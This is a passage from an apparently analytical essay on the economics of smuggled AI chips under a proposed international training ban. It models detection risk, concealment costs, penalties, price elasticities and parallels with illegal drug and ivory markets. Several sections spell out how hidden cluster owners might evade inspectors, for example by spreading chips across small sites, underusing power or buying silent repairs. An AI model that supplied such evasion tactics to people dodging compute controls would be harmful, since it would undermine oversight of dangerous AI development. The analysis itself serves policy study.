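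The 3% is only an example, but small individual risks could add up to it. If 18 people know about the cluster, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the risk from informers alone is about 3% a month. A close-knit group might be safer, and a large reward would raise the risk for any group.

An illegal training run would probably last no more than about two years. Parshall calculates that under a treaty like MIRI's, a longer run would not be worth starting, because someone who began later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in two years would take about 1,600 H100s.

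An owner who needs only one run just over the limit is much less likely to be discovered than one who wants to stay in business. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and if the risk of discovery is 3% a month, the chance of discovery in that time is only about 1%. Assembling the cluster adds to the risk, and the owner may want to keep it for more experiments.

The calculation also gives every owner the same risk. But some would hide better than others, and they would make up most of those who lasted a year. If half of all owners faced a risk of 6% a month and the other half faced none, the average risk would start at 3% a month, but 61% of all owners would last two years.

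How high q needs to be depends on what the owner hopes to gain. Parshall quotes a rule from the theory of inspections, by which a rational owner cheats only if

q < gain / (gain + penalty)

The formula for W gives the same result for an owner who gets the chip free and spends nothing on hiding it. Someone who stands to gain nine times the penalty would go ahead unless q was at least 90%. Aiming higher takes fairly few extra inspections, since by Parshall's estimate a 99% chance of detection takes only about 1.4 times as many as a 95% chance.

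### Extra spending and lost computation

Someone who runs a cluster openly also pays for electricity, cooling and repairs, so c includes only the extra cost of hiding. The owner of a hidden cluster may have to pay staff more to take the risk and keep quiet, and can't borrow against the chips from an ordinary lender. Nobody has published an estimate of this extra cost per chip.

Repairs make a cluster harder to keep hidden. Parshall expects a technician to make about one visit a year for every 16 chips, or about 300 a year for a cluster of 5,000. The number could be higher. People in the Chinese repair trade told Reuters that a chip runs for two to five years between repairs, and at that rate 5,000 chips would need 1,000 to 2,500 repairs a year. Someone who owns chips openly can send them to a shop, but someone hiding them has to find a repairer who won't talk or do without the broken chips,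 which lowers e.

Attempts to avoid detection can lower e much further. An owner who runs the chips only half the time, so that their power use looks more like that of an ordinary business, gets half as much computation and would have to hide twice as many chips to make up for it. Efforts to reduce q therefore tend to make c or e worse.

The formula gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Suppose a company would pay $3 million, about what dealers in China were asking in late 2026, for an eight-chip B300 server that it could use openly. If q is 52% and hiding halves the useful computation, the server is worth 0.48 × 0.5 × $3 million, or about $720,000, to the company, assuming it loses no revenue by staying hidden. That is still more than the American factory price of about $550,000. Concealment costs and the expected penalty would have to total about $170,000 before the company would refuse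 to buy at that price.

A company that valued the same server at $1.1 million, twice the factory price, would drop out much sooner, because after the same deductions the server would be worth only about $265,000 to it, before any penalty. With these numbers, which are only illustrative, the risk and inconvenience of hiding are enough to deter an ordinary buyer, but deterring the most eager buyers would also require the threat of a substantial punishment.

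### Many small sites

An owner might try to hide a cluster by spreading its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that under the treaty's first definition of a cluster, this would have made illegal training more expensive but still feasible. MIRI responded by adding a memory limit, so a cluster now has to be registered if its chips have more memory than 16 H100s, even if they are no faster.

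According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the operator to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician ever reported the network. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments, because nobody has trained a frontier model this way.

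Parshall's simulations suggest that the memory limit hinders the largest runs most. For an operator who uses the smallest sites, it raises the number of sites needed by only about 15% at 10^25 FLOP, but more than doubles it at 10^26 and multiplies it by 26 at 10^27. The amendment therefore makes it much harder to compete secretly with the largest models, but adds little protection against runs closer to the treaty's limit.

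### Better algorithms, smaller clusters

All these costs fall if better algorithms let an owner train a dangerous model with less computation. Suppose such a model takes 10,000 H100s today, a cluster that intelligence services could probably find. If the computation needed kept falling to a third each year under a ban, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, an owner could train the model in the same time with about 1,100 chips after two years and about 120 after four. After six years it would take 14, fewer than the 16 that anyone may keep without registering.

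The owner could also keep the cluster the same size and finish sooner. A run that would take two years if it started today would take eight months if it started a year from now. With a 3% risk of discovery each month, the chance of finishing undiscovered would rise from 48% to 78%.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as violations require less computation. Inspectors can still check registered chips one by one and track new ones from the factory.

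Algorithms can also improve in jumps, which would give inspectors little time to adjust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress. They also warn that AI capable of automating AI research could make up for a lack of hardware by finding more efficient algorithms.

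The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would probably slow the decline but not stop it. Parshall assumes that under a treaty like MIRI's, algorithms would still become 50% more efficient each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 2,000 after four years and 900 after six. Clusters of those sizes would be harder to find than the original, but much easier to find than one of 14 chips.

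It is uncertain whether governments could enforce even that. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and researchers need relatively few chips.

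In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that new algorithms spread to secret projects but computing power does not. Plan A therefore lets lawful computing power grow while slowing algorithmic progress, so that a hidden cluster falls further behind the lawful ones. The project says it is still very uncertain about its estimates for secret projects. Under the MIRI draft, lawful developers of general models would make almost no progress, so a hidden cluster that lasted long enough could overtake them.

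## What an illegally trained model is worth to its maker

A company buys training chips because it expects to make money from the model. Economists call this derived demand. When the model's expected earnings fall, the amount a buyer will pay for chips usually falls by a larger percentage. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring in $100 million and needs $40 million for staff, electricity and data. It could pay up to $60 million for chips. If a training ban leaves it with a few discreet customers and $50 million in revenue, the most it could pay for chips falls by five sixths, to $10 million.

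In the formula for W, m is the share of a chip's value that an illegal user can realize. In this example, it falls from one to one sixth. The earlier B300 example, in which hiding cut the value of a $3 million server to $720,000, assumed that m stayed at one. The company in that example is one of the keenest buyers in today's market, but if m were below about 0.76, it would not pay even the American factory price of $550,000, before counting any concealment costs or penalty.

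### Customers, investors and staff

Anthropic's recent figures show how much a frontier developer depends on selling openly. Nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its five biggest customers provide about a quarter, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). These cloud companies and large customers have lawful businesses to protect and would probably drop a supplier whose model was illegal. Anthropic also has 11,900 business customers that each pay more than $100,000 a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A hidden developer could not sell to thousands of companies without someone reporting it.

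OpenAI depends heavily on investors as well. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Investors cover such losses because they hope to share in later profits or sell their shares for more. Nobody could list a secret laboratory on a stock exchange, and no court would enforce its investors' claims. Even OpenAI, which operates legally, has had to give investors more time to join its latest $20 billion funding round, and it pays a lot to borrow because it has no credit rating.

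Anthropic has needed much less outside money so far. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. In the first half of 2026, its operations for the first time produced more cash than they used. But that cash came from $16.3 billion of open sales, which a hidden developer would not have either. Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, and Tully calculates that it can't cancel 70% of them. A supplier would be very unlikely to agree to such terms with a customer it could not sue.

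Staying at the frontier costs these sums, but a single illegal run would cost far less. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 1,000 chips that could pass the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days would cost about $31 million. The 1,600 that could reach 10^26 FLOP in two years would cost $50 million, or $100 million if smugglers charged double. A rich individual or a medium-sized company could pay that without investors. One determined owner could therefore still try a large run without outside finance, even though losing it would prevent anyone from building a secret company like OpenAI.

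That owner would still lack most of what a frontier company spends its money on. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research normally includes many failed experiments. A hidden laboratory could skip some of them by copying published methods, but would then struggle to improve on those methods. It would also be competing with what the industry had achieved before the ban, and the industry's spending has grown quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

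Secrecy would make recruiting harder. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026 and warned investors that people who had joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values. An illegal laboratory would have to approach people privately, and anyone who turned it down could report it. The laboratory could not publish results to attract staff and customers, so m would fall further. Outside researchers would also be unable to find mistakes in its unpublished work.

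Other losses affect the formula mainly through c and e. No ordinary insurer would cover an illegal cluster, so the owner would pay for any fire damage and could not safely report a theft to the police. Losing Nvidia's support would probably matter less, because Chinese owners already manage without it.

### Would research go underground?

Opponents of a pause have argued since 2023 that it would push AI research into worse places. A developer in a country with a ban could rent chips in a country without one and direct the work remotely. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to move, and governments outside the ban would try to attract them. A laboratory already breaking the law would also have little reason to spend time on safety. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month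 pause, adds that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have countless lawful uses.

Brookings's objection about detection assumed an American moratorium in which companies certify their own compliance. It is weaker against a treaty that tracks chips, although small clusters would still be hard to find. Scher and colleagues also consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips remotely in a third. Their draft would require each of the three states to stop its part of the project. A state outside the treaty could ignore this, but members would by default refuse to sell it chips. Its companies could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would check that the chips weren't being used for banned training.

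The argument about laxer countries therefore depends on whether a country with plenty of chips stays out of the ban. If China stayed out, the argument would be largely right, since China has a large stock of AI chips and can make some of its own. If both China and the United States joined, a developer who wanted to leave would have far fewer places to go.

Some people who favour a ban would be glad to see research go underground, because they expect it to be much less productive there. Each advance in AI builds on earlier ones, and today researchers learn about many of them from papers and from colleagues who change jobs. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of making the next breakthrough each month, and the field needs ten breakthroughs, one after another. The laboratories will need about 15 months on average if they share every result. If they work in isolation, each will need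 about 100 months on average, and the first to finish will probably take around five years.

Real secret laboratories would do somewhat better than this. They would start with everything published before the ban, and could learn from one another through leaks or theft. They could also use existing models as research assistants. Automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its 2026 prospectus. With the strongest existing models, a small group could achieve much more than it could have a few years ago.

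The two sides are partly measuring different things: the chance that a secret project takes the lead, and the demand for chips. A secret project has little chance of taking the lead today, because companies that train openly move much faster, but under a ban it might eventually pass them. If a ban cut the number of secret projects from 20 to two but raised each one's chance of taking the lead from 0.1% to 2%, the overall chance would double, from about 2% to about 4%. Demand for chips could still fall sharply, since two projects with hardly any revenue would buy far fewer chips than a whole industry.

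### Lawful chips for running existing models

Most companies that use AI do not need to build new models, and the MIRI draft would let them keep running existing ones on monitored chips. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger monitored facility, but could still use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Companies could also adapt existing models to their own needs. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) that the model learns from. The 10^22 FLOP that the draft allows without permission is therefore enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens, many times more text than most companies have. The electrical appliance maker that ordered 2,400 H100s could probably do what it wanted within this limit, even if some of the work involved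 training.

Without figures on how owners divide smuggled chips between training and inference, we can only say what different splits would imply. The table assumes that nine in ten of those who want inference would switch to lawful chips, and that everyone who wants to do prohibited training would carry on. The second assumption is deliberately unrealistic, to separate the effect of a lawful alternative from the effects of lost revenue and the risk of punishment.

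| Share of smuggled capacity wanted for prohibited training | Demand that moves to lawful chips | Demand that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 37% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 70% | 27% | 73% |

If demand under a ban matched Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, lawful chips would replace 130,000 to 300,000 of them. Judging by Anthropic's spending, a frontier developer would be near the bottom row because it uses most of its computing power for research. Smaller companies that mainly want a chatbot would be nearer the top. Black-market demand apparently fell when the H20 returned in 2025, which suggests that at least some buyers were happy with a lawful chip that was worse for training.

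Many companies train a model for a few months and then use the same chips to run it for customers. Under a ban, if such a company gave up large-scale training, it could buy all the chips it still needed from a licensed dealer and would no longer need smuggled ones.

Lawful computing power might also become cheaper. If Anthropic and its competitors stopped most of their research, the chips used for it would be free to run existing models, and the chips' owners would need new customers. Anthropic would still owe money under contracts it can't cancel, although its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It would therefore have good reason to rent out spare capacity at a low price. Low prices might not last, because the draft would let the United States and China cap the number of new chips made each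 year.

Lawful chips could also be poor substitutes. Inspectors could require slower connections between chips or limit the chips' speed, so that owners can run models on them but not train large ones. Owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing AI could do little to speed up the development of superintelligence. They accept that a ban on more capable models would have to restrict inference as well as training. A ban that began in 2027 might therefore allow less inference than the 2025 draft does, and every restriction on lawful inference would give smugglers more customers.

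Access to lawful inference would also give the companies with the most expertise the strongest reason to obey the ban, because they are established businesses with revenue to lose. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from its customers in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on computing to serve them. If it stopped training, it could keep selling its existing models, at least until competition between unchanging products pushed prices down. A conviction for illegal training would put all of that revenue at risk, so the penalty F would be far larger for Anthropic than for a start-up with no other business.

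### Scarcity and secret uses

An illegal model could be worth more than an openly trained one if everybody else had stopped training, because its owner would have no new competitors and could charge more. That could push m above one. But the model would have to be better than the best one people could still use lawfully. With today's methods, a hidden run that barely exceeded the limit would produce a model worse than some that anyone can already download, so its maker would have taken a large risk for something with no scarcity value.

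An owner could get ahead more cheaply by training a freely available model further, which the draft's stricter limit on retraining is meant to prevent. A hidden laboratory would also benefit as time passed, because its methods could improve while the lawful models stayed the same. An illegal model would therefore have little scarcity value when the ban began, but that value could rise the longer the ban lasted.

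For the hidden B300 server to be worth $3 million again, m would have to be a little over four, before concealment costs and penalties. The owner would have to earn more than four times what it could have earned in an open market, while hiding the model's origin from its customers. This is possible. OpenAI loses money partly because it has to keep up with strong competitors, and a sole supplier might make a large profit from similar technology. But each new hidden model of the same quality would reduce the advantage of the others, so scarcity can make chips extremely attractive to a few buyers, but not to hundreds.

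A company could avoid having to sell the model by using it only in its own business. Suppose a trading firm has $10 billion of its own and expects a better model to raise its returns by one percentage point a year for three years, or $300 million. If it has a 48% chance of finishing a two-year training run undiscovered, the expected gain is about $144 million. The 1,600 H100s it needs would cost $50 million at 2025 prices, leaving $94 million to cover staff, concealment and the expected penalty. But if getting caught also cost the firm a year's ordinary profit of $500 million, the expected loss from that alone would be $260 million, and the plan would lose money on average.

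Using the model would be easier to hide than training it. After training, the trading firm could dispose of the large cluster and run the model on machines that nobody has to register. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. The firm would still have to explain its success to employees and auditors, and lawful models might give it much of the same advantage. In-house use is most attractive to someone who can profit from a small improvement without revealing how they achieved it, and who has no valuable lawful business to lose.

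Finally, some people would want to run existing models where no inspector could see them. They might include criminals, armed forces, and companies that distrust foreign inspectors. Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half sales, that would be roughly $0.8 to $1.1 billion. Customers who break a supplier's rules can therefore bring in a lot of money, but the estimate is weak evidence of how many would buy smuggled chips, because these customers were using an ordinary commercial service and Anthropic's rules differ from a treaty's.

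Most of this demand would not need the black market either. Anyone could run a downloaded model on a cluster too small to need registering, and the draft's inspectors would check for prohibited training rather than read customers' conversations. Only someone who wanted to run models on a large scale and in complete privacy would have to hide a cluster. The number of such buyers could grow if governments restricted what people may do with existing models.

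## How falling demand and rising prices combine

The MIRI draft's limits on training would make an unregistered chip less valuable to most buyers, and its rules on tracking and resale would make one harder for smugglers to get. Both changes should reduce the number of chips sold illegally, but the first tends to lower the price and the second tends to raise it. The price affects how much smugglers earn and who ends up with the chips. The best guide to the combined effect is economic theory, much of it written about illegal drugs.

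### Penalties on sellers and penalties on buyers

Penalties on sellers tend to raise the price of smuggled chips, while penalties on buyers tend to lower it, because people who might go to prison want a better deal in return for the risk. A training ban with no chip controls would penalize only buyers, so it would push the black-market price down. If smuggled chips became more expensive after a treaty, the most likely cause would be the chip controls that came with it.

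How far the price would fall without those controls depends on how easily smugglers can change the number of chips they deliver. Suppose a ban halves the number of chips buyers want at each price. If smugglers compete and can deliver any number at the same cost per chip, the price already equals that cost, so it would stay the same and sales would halve. At the other extreme, a fixed number of chips gets through whatever the price, so smugglers would have to cut the price until they sold them all. If cutting the price to a quarter only doubles the number buyers want, the price of a $3 million B300 server would fall to $750,000. Smugglers would lose half their revenue in the first case and three quarters in the second.

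The rental market provides a small example from November 2026, when Washington stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Data centers across Asia were left with spare capacity and tried to rent it to American customers, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. American rents fell 7% that autumn, interrupting a steady climb from $4.55 an hour to $7.72 over the previous year. Part of the fall may have come before the new rule, and new B300 orders still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there was no general glut. But a fall in rents is what one would expect when data centers lose a group of customers.

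A training ban might also increase the supply of illegal chips at first. Some companies that already own smuggled clusters would stop large-scale training but would not want to tell inspectors where the chips came from. Unless the government offered them an amnesty or a good price, they might sell the chips to someone who still wanted to train.

### What smugglers charge for risk

In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug dealers seek profit, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. Those costs include seized goods and compensation for danger, like the higher pay deep-sea divers receive. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010), Caulkins and Reuter estimate that compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, and compensation for physical danger another 33%.

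If police seize a third of shipments, smugglers have to ship 1.5 units for every one they deliver. A gram of cocaine costs barely $1 when it leaves Colombia and over $100 on the street in Chicago, so replacing cocaine seized as it leaves Colombia adds only about 50 cents to the cost of each gram delivered. Partly for this reason, Reuter and Kleiman expected tougher action against importers to have a modest effect on retail prices. A B300 server costs about $550,000 at the factory. At the same seizure rate, replacing seized servers would add $275,000 to the cost of each one delivered, so seizures should raise the price of smuggled chips far more than they raise the price of cocaine.

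The theory assumes that sellers compete and that the market has had time to adjust. It does not easily explain why American cocaine prices fell by about three quarters between 1985 and 2005, although a seller's risk of prison probably rose more than fivefold. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) concludes that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels but finds little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. If the same is true of chips, a treaty might not raise prices much in China, where export controls already make Nvidia's best chips scarce. Prices would rise more in countries where anyone can now buy those chips legally.

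Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned the argument about risk into a formula. They assume that sellers compete, that each unit costs the same to supply however many they sell, and that a seller who gets caught loses the goods and pays a penalty. The price then settles where a seller just breaks even on average:

price = (cost of the good + cost of evasion + p × penalty) / (1 − p)

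Suppose a smuggler pays $550,000 for a server and $50,000 to evade the authorities. He has a 20% chance of getting caught, in which case he earns nothing from the server and faces a penalty worth $500,000. To break even on average, he must charge $875,000. If the penalty doubles, that price rises to $1 million. Smugglers as a group make no more than before, because the extra income only covers the extra punishment, but those who escape now make $400,000 on each server instead of $275,000. Becker and colleagues think such profits give traffickers the means to corrupt officials and a reason to kill police officers and competitors.

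The same formula suggests that the price of a B300 server in late 2026 was well above the cost of smuggling one. Even if smugglers lost a quarter of their shipments, they would break even at $3 million only if the penalty were worth $6.6 million per server. That seems too high for traders who may handle dozens of servers at a time. Scarcity and speculation probably accounted for a large part of the price, and both could fade quickly if ordinary buyers left. The market was therefore not in the settled state that both theories assume. Caulkins and Reuter think drug markets also spend long periods out of balance.

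### A test for smugglers' revenue

How much customers cut back when a price rises is called the price elasticity of demand, usually written ε. It is the percentage fall in the quantity they buy when the price rises by one percent. Economists call demand inelastic if ε is below one and elastic if it is above one. A convenient way to describe demand for smuggled chips is

Q = A·P^(−ε)

where Q is the number of chips that buyers want, P is the price and A is the overall strength of demand. Smugglers' revenue is price times quantity, or A·P^(1−ε). Suppose a treaty multiplies A by s, because some buyers leave and others will pay less, and its chip controls multiply the price by k. Then

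- the number of chips changes by a factor of s·k^(−ε)
- smugglers' revenue changes by a factor of s·k^(1−ε)

Higher prices always reduce the number of chips sold, but their effect on revenue depends on ε. The table gives the results for a fourfold price rise. The factors in the middle columns are for otherwise unchanged demand (s = 1), so they must be multiplied by s to include the loss of buyers.

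| ε | Factor for chips sold, k = 4 | Factor for revenue, k = 4 | Revenue falls if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | s is below 0.5 |
| 0.78 | 0.34 | 1.36 | s is below 0.74 |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.87 | s is 1 or less |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | s is 1 or less |

A fourfold rise is large, but the Chinese price of a B300 server rose by roughly that much between April and late November 2026.

The earlier estimates of hiding costs and lawful alternatives give a rough value for s. If lawful inference draws away 45% of demand, the middle case in the earlier table, and hiding cuts what the remaining buyers will pay to 24% of what it was, as in the example where a $3 million server was worth $720,000 to a company that had to hide it, then s is 0.55 × 0.24^ε with this demand curve. If ε is 0.5, s is about 0.27. A fourfold price rise would leave smugglers with 54% of their old revenue and 13% of their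 old unit sales, and the price would have to rise about fourteenfold for revenue to recover fully. If ε is 1.5, the same fourfold rise would leave them with about 3% of their old revenue.

A weaker ban could increase smugglers' revenue. If only 20% of demand moved to lawful chips and the need to hide cut what the remaining buyers would pay by 40%, s would be about 0.62 with ε at 0.5, and a fourfold price rise would increase revenue by 24%. A government that wants to reduce smugglers' revenue would do worst if it controlled chips tightly but did little to enforce the ban against the people who use them.

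Suppose a chip sells for $100,000 in a market where the elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.5. If penalties on smugglers raise the price to $400,000, sales halve and revenue doubles. If instead the price stays at $100,000 but buyers bear an extra $300,000 in concealment costs and expected punishment, the chip still costs them $400,000 in all, which Becker and colleagues call its full price, and sales again halve. But smugglers don't receive the extra $300,000, so their revenue also halves.

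Becker and colleagues use a similar calculation to criticize the American war on drugs, which mostly punishes sellers. When demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement draws more money and labour into the trade even as consumption falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, they calculate that such a policy is worthwhile only if each extra unit harms society by more than twice its value to the user. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would say that a dangerous training run easily exceeds that threshold. The criticism applies more strongly to chips wanted only for running a chatbot, which do much less harm.

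They also argue that taxing a legal good can reduce its use more cheaply than banning it. The police then only need to make illegal selling less profitable than legal selling, and few people will sell illegally. The MIRI draft bans training above its limit, so there is no legal training above that limit to tax. But its licensed market for inference chips has a similar advantage, because the treaty could raise smugglers' costs substantially without making chatbot companies pay more.

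### How strongly buyers respond to price

Nobody has measured ε for smuggled chips. The nearest estimates are for lawful customers who pay for AI models by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one, based on data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many competing models. Lisk (2026) also studied OpenRouter and found an average elasticity of about 0.78 for groups of similar models. Customers can switch groups when one becomes too expensive, so a price rise across all models would probably reduce use by even less.

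These numbers fall on either side of one, the value at which higher prices stop raising smugglers' revenue and start to lower it. They are also weak evidence about chips, because token buyers can cut back from one day to the next, while cluster buyers commit money for years. In addition, the customers were all buying legally, and the data does not include a fourfold price increase caused by a police crackdown.

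Chips are only part of the cost of running or training a model, so demand for chips should be less sensitive to price than demand for AI. Suppose chips account for half the cost of an AI service, and the provider cannot deliver the same service with fewer of them. A 10% rise in chip prices then raises the cost of the service by 5%. If the elasticity for tokens is 1.1, use of the service falls by 5.5%, and demand for chips falls with it, which makes the elasticity for chips about 0.55. Demand for AI could therefore be slightly elastic while demand for chips is clearly inelastic.

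Alternatives, by contrast, make demand more elastic. A Chinese company that thinks a B300 is too expensive can buy Huawei chips or use the older Nvidia chips it already has, so ε may be fairly high today. A training ban would make demand more elastic among buyers who wanted only inference, because they could also buy from licensed dealers, but less elastic among buyers set on an illegal training run, because they would lose most of their alternatives.

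As the first group left, the second would make up a growing share of the market. Becker and colleagues point out that the customers who gain least from a purchase are the easiest to deter. A value of ε estimated from today's market would therefore be too high for the market under a ban, and chip controls would be more likely to raise smugglers' revenue from each remaining customer. Illegal drugs may be a reasonable comparison for such a market. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about 0.5, though they call none of the estimates reliable.

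### A firm and a state under the same ban

The buyer's formula, W = (1 − q)·m·e·V − c − q·F, shows how much W could differ among the remaining buyers. Both buyers in the table have V = $375,000, one eighth of the late-2026 Chinese price of a B300 server. The other inputs are invented for illustration.

| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value it can realize (m) | 0.3 | 3 |
| Share of useful computation left (e) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
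| Chance of getting caught (q) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Concealment cost per chip (c) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Penalty per chip (F) | $100,000 | $0 |
| Willingness to pay (W) | about −$26,000 | $610,000 |

The firm expects the chip to bring in about $34,000 after the losses from secrecy and the risk of a raid, but expects to spend $60,000 on concealment and punishment, so it would refuse the chip even if it were free. The state expects the chip to be worth $630,000 and would pay over 60% more than buyers pay today. It might want a model for intelligence work or cyberattacks rather than for sale, so it loses nothing by having no customers, and a monopoly on such a model could make each chip worth several times its commercial value.

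Changing one number would not easily bring the firm back into the market. If m, the share of the chip's open value that the firm realizes, were a little over half instead of 30%, the firm would accept a free chip. It would pay the American factory price of about $69,000 only if m were at least 1.14, which would mean earning more in secret than it could in the open. Even with no chance of getting caught, it would pay only $36,000, about half the factory price.

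Several changes together could have that effect. If the firm used the model only in its own business, m might be 0.8. If it also needed just one short training run, q might be 0.1. The firm would then pay $105,000 for a chip, enough to cover the factory price and a markup of about 50%.

The state's high bid depends much more on the invented numbers. The state would pay less than today's price if m were below 1.9 or its chance of getting caught were above 56%. The weakest assumption is probably that the penalty is zero. The sanctions and attacks that the MIRI draft allows could cost a state a great deal, even though no court can imprison it. If the state expected to lose $3.9 billion when caught with a cluster of 5,000 chips, its bid would fall to today's price.

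Only much larger changes would make the state stop buying altogether. If only m changed, the state would still pay the factory price as long as m was above 0.42. With m at its original value, a state buying 5,000 chips would stop only if the loss on discovery exceeded about $9 billion, and a bigger cluster would spread the same loss over more chips. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much a state would pay, but it gives a fairly strong reason to expect that some states would still buy.

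### Who gets the remaining chips

A state willing to pay $610,000 for a chip may not have to. If several smugglers can deliver chips for $125,000 each, competition will keep the price close to that. If only one smuggler has chips to sell, it can charge nearly $610,000. How much a desperate buyer raises prices therefore depends on how many smugglers stay in business after ordinary customers leave.

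A training ban could shrink the black market and still make a dangerous training run harder to prevent, because a state that keeps buying chips would get more of them for the same money. Suppose firms buy 50,000 smuggled chips a year at $375,000 each, and a state spends $1 billion at the same price and gets about 2,700. A ban then drives all the firms out, and the price falls to $125,000. The trade shrinks from 52,700 chips to 8,000, and smugglers' revenue falls from nearly $20 billion to $1 billion. But the state now buys all 8,000 of those chips, three times as many as before, for the same $1 billion.

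If chip controls had pushed the price up to $600,000 instead, the same budget would have bought about 1,700. Higher prices can therefore enrich smugglers and still make the world safer, at least when the remaining buyers have limited budgets. A state that needed a cluster of a particular size, and could afford it at any likely price, would buy the same cluster either way, so the fall in sales to everyone else would not reduce the danger from that state.

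The loss of ordinary customers could still hurt such a buyer by making the trade easier to police. If investigators can intercept 1,000 servers a year, a smuggler has a 10% chance of losing each server when the trade ships 10,000, and a 50% chance when it ships 2,000. With the costs used earlier for evasion and punishment, the break-even price would rise from about $720,000 to $1.7 million. Investigators would probably not keep intercepting 1,000 a year, because they would catch the careless smugglers first. A smaller trade would also have fewer dealers and repair shops, so a buyer who needed thousands of chips would have fewer places to look and would stand out more in each.

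Caulkins and Reuter describe a similar possibility for drugs. A market may need a minimum number of customers to keep its product generally available, so enough pressure could in principle tip a mass market into a much smaller one where buyers struggle to find a seller. They cite cases where enforcement may have stopped a small market from growing, but none where it shrank an established mass market in this way. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips had already reached China by the end of 2025, so a training ban would have to shrink an established market, which is the harder task. Unlike most drug enforcement, though, it would give many customers a lawful product to buy instead.

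## What earlier bans did to illegal trade

Nobody can yet measure how far a training ban would cut demand for smuggled chips, but usable data exist for four earlier bans on things people wanted to use. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021 and closed its legal ivory trade at the end of 2017. The United States banned the alcohol trade from 1920 to 1933, and in 1996 it stopped the production and import of CFCs, a family of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The four laws differ in whether they applied to the people who used the product.

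| Ban | Supply | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, China | Selling mining machines stayed legal until 2026 | Illegal |
| Ivory, China | Illegal | Carving for sale illegal; keeping lawfully bought pieces legal |
| CFCs, United States | Making or importing new CFCs illegal; selling old or recycled stock legal | Legal |
| Alcohol, United States | Illegal | Drinking legal |

If penalties on buyers lower prices and penalties on sellers raise them, prices should have fallen in the two Chinese cases and risen in the two American ones.

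### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that only guess numbers. About every ten minutes a guess succeeds, and the miner who made it receives newly issued bitcoin. A miner's income depends on its share of all the guesses, so miners fill warehouses with machines and look for cheap electricity. Miners measure capacity in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses per second. Mining is the closest of the four cases to AI training, because a mine is also a building full of hot computers that draws power day and night.

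In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet promised a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and within weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. In September the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, and ten other central bodies issued a notice that prohibited new mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones. Beijing would also judge local governments partly on whether they kept new mines out, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

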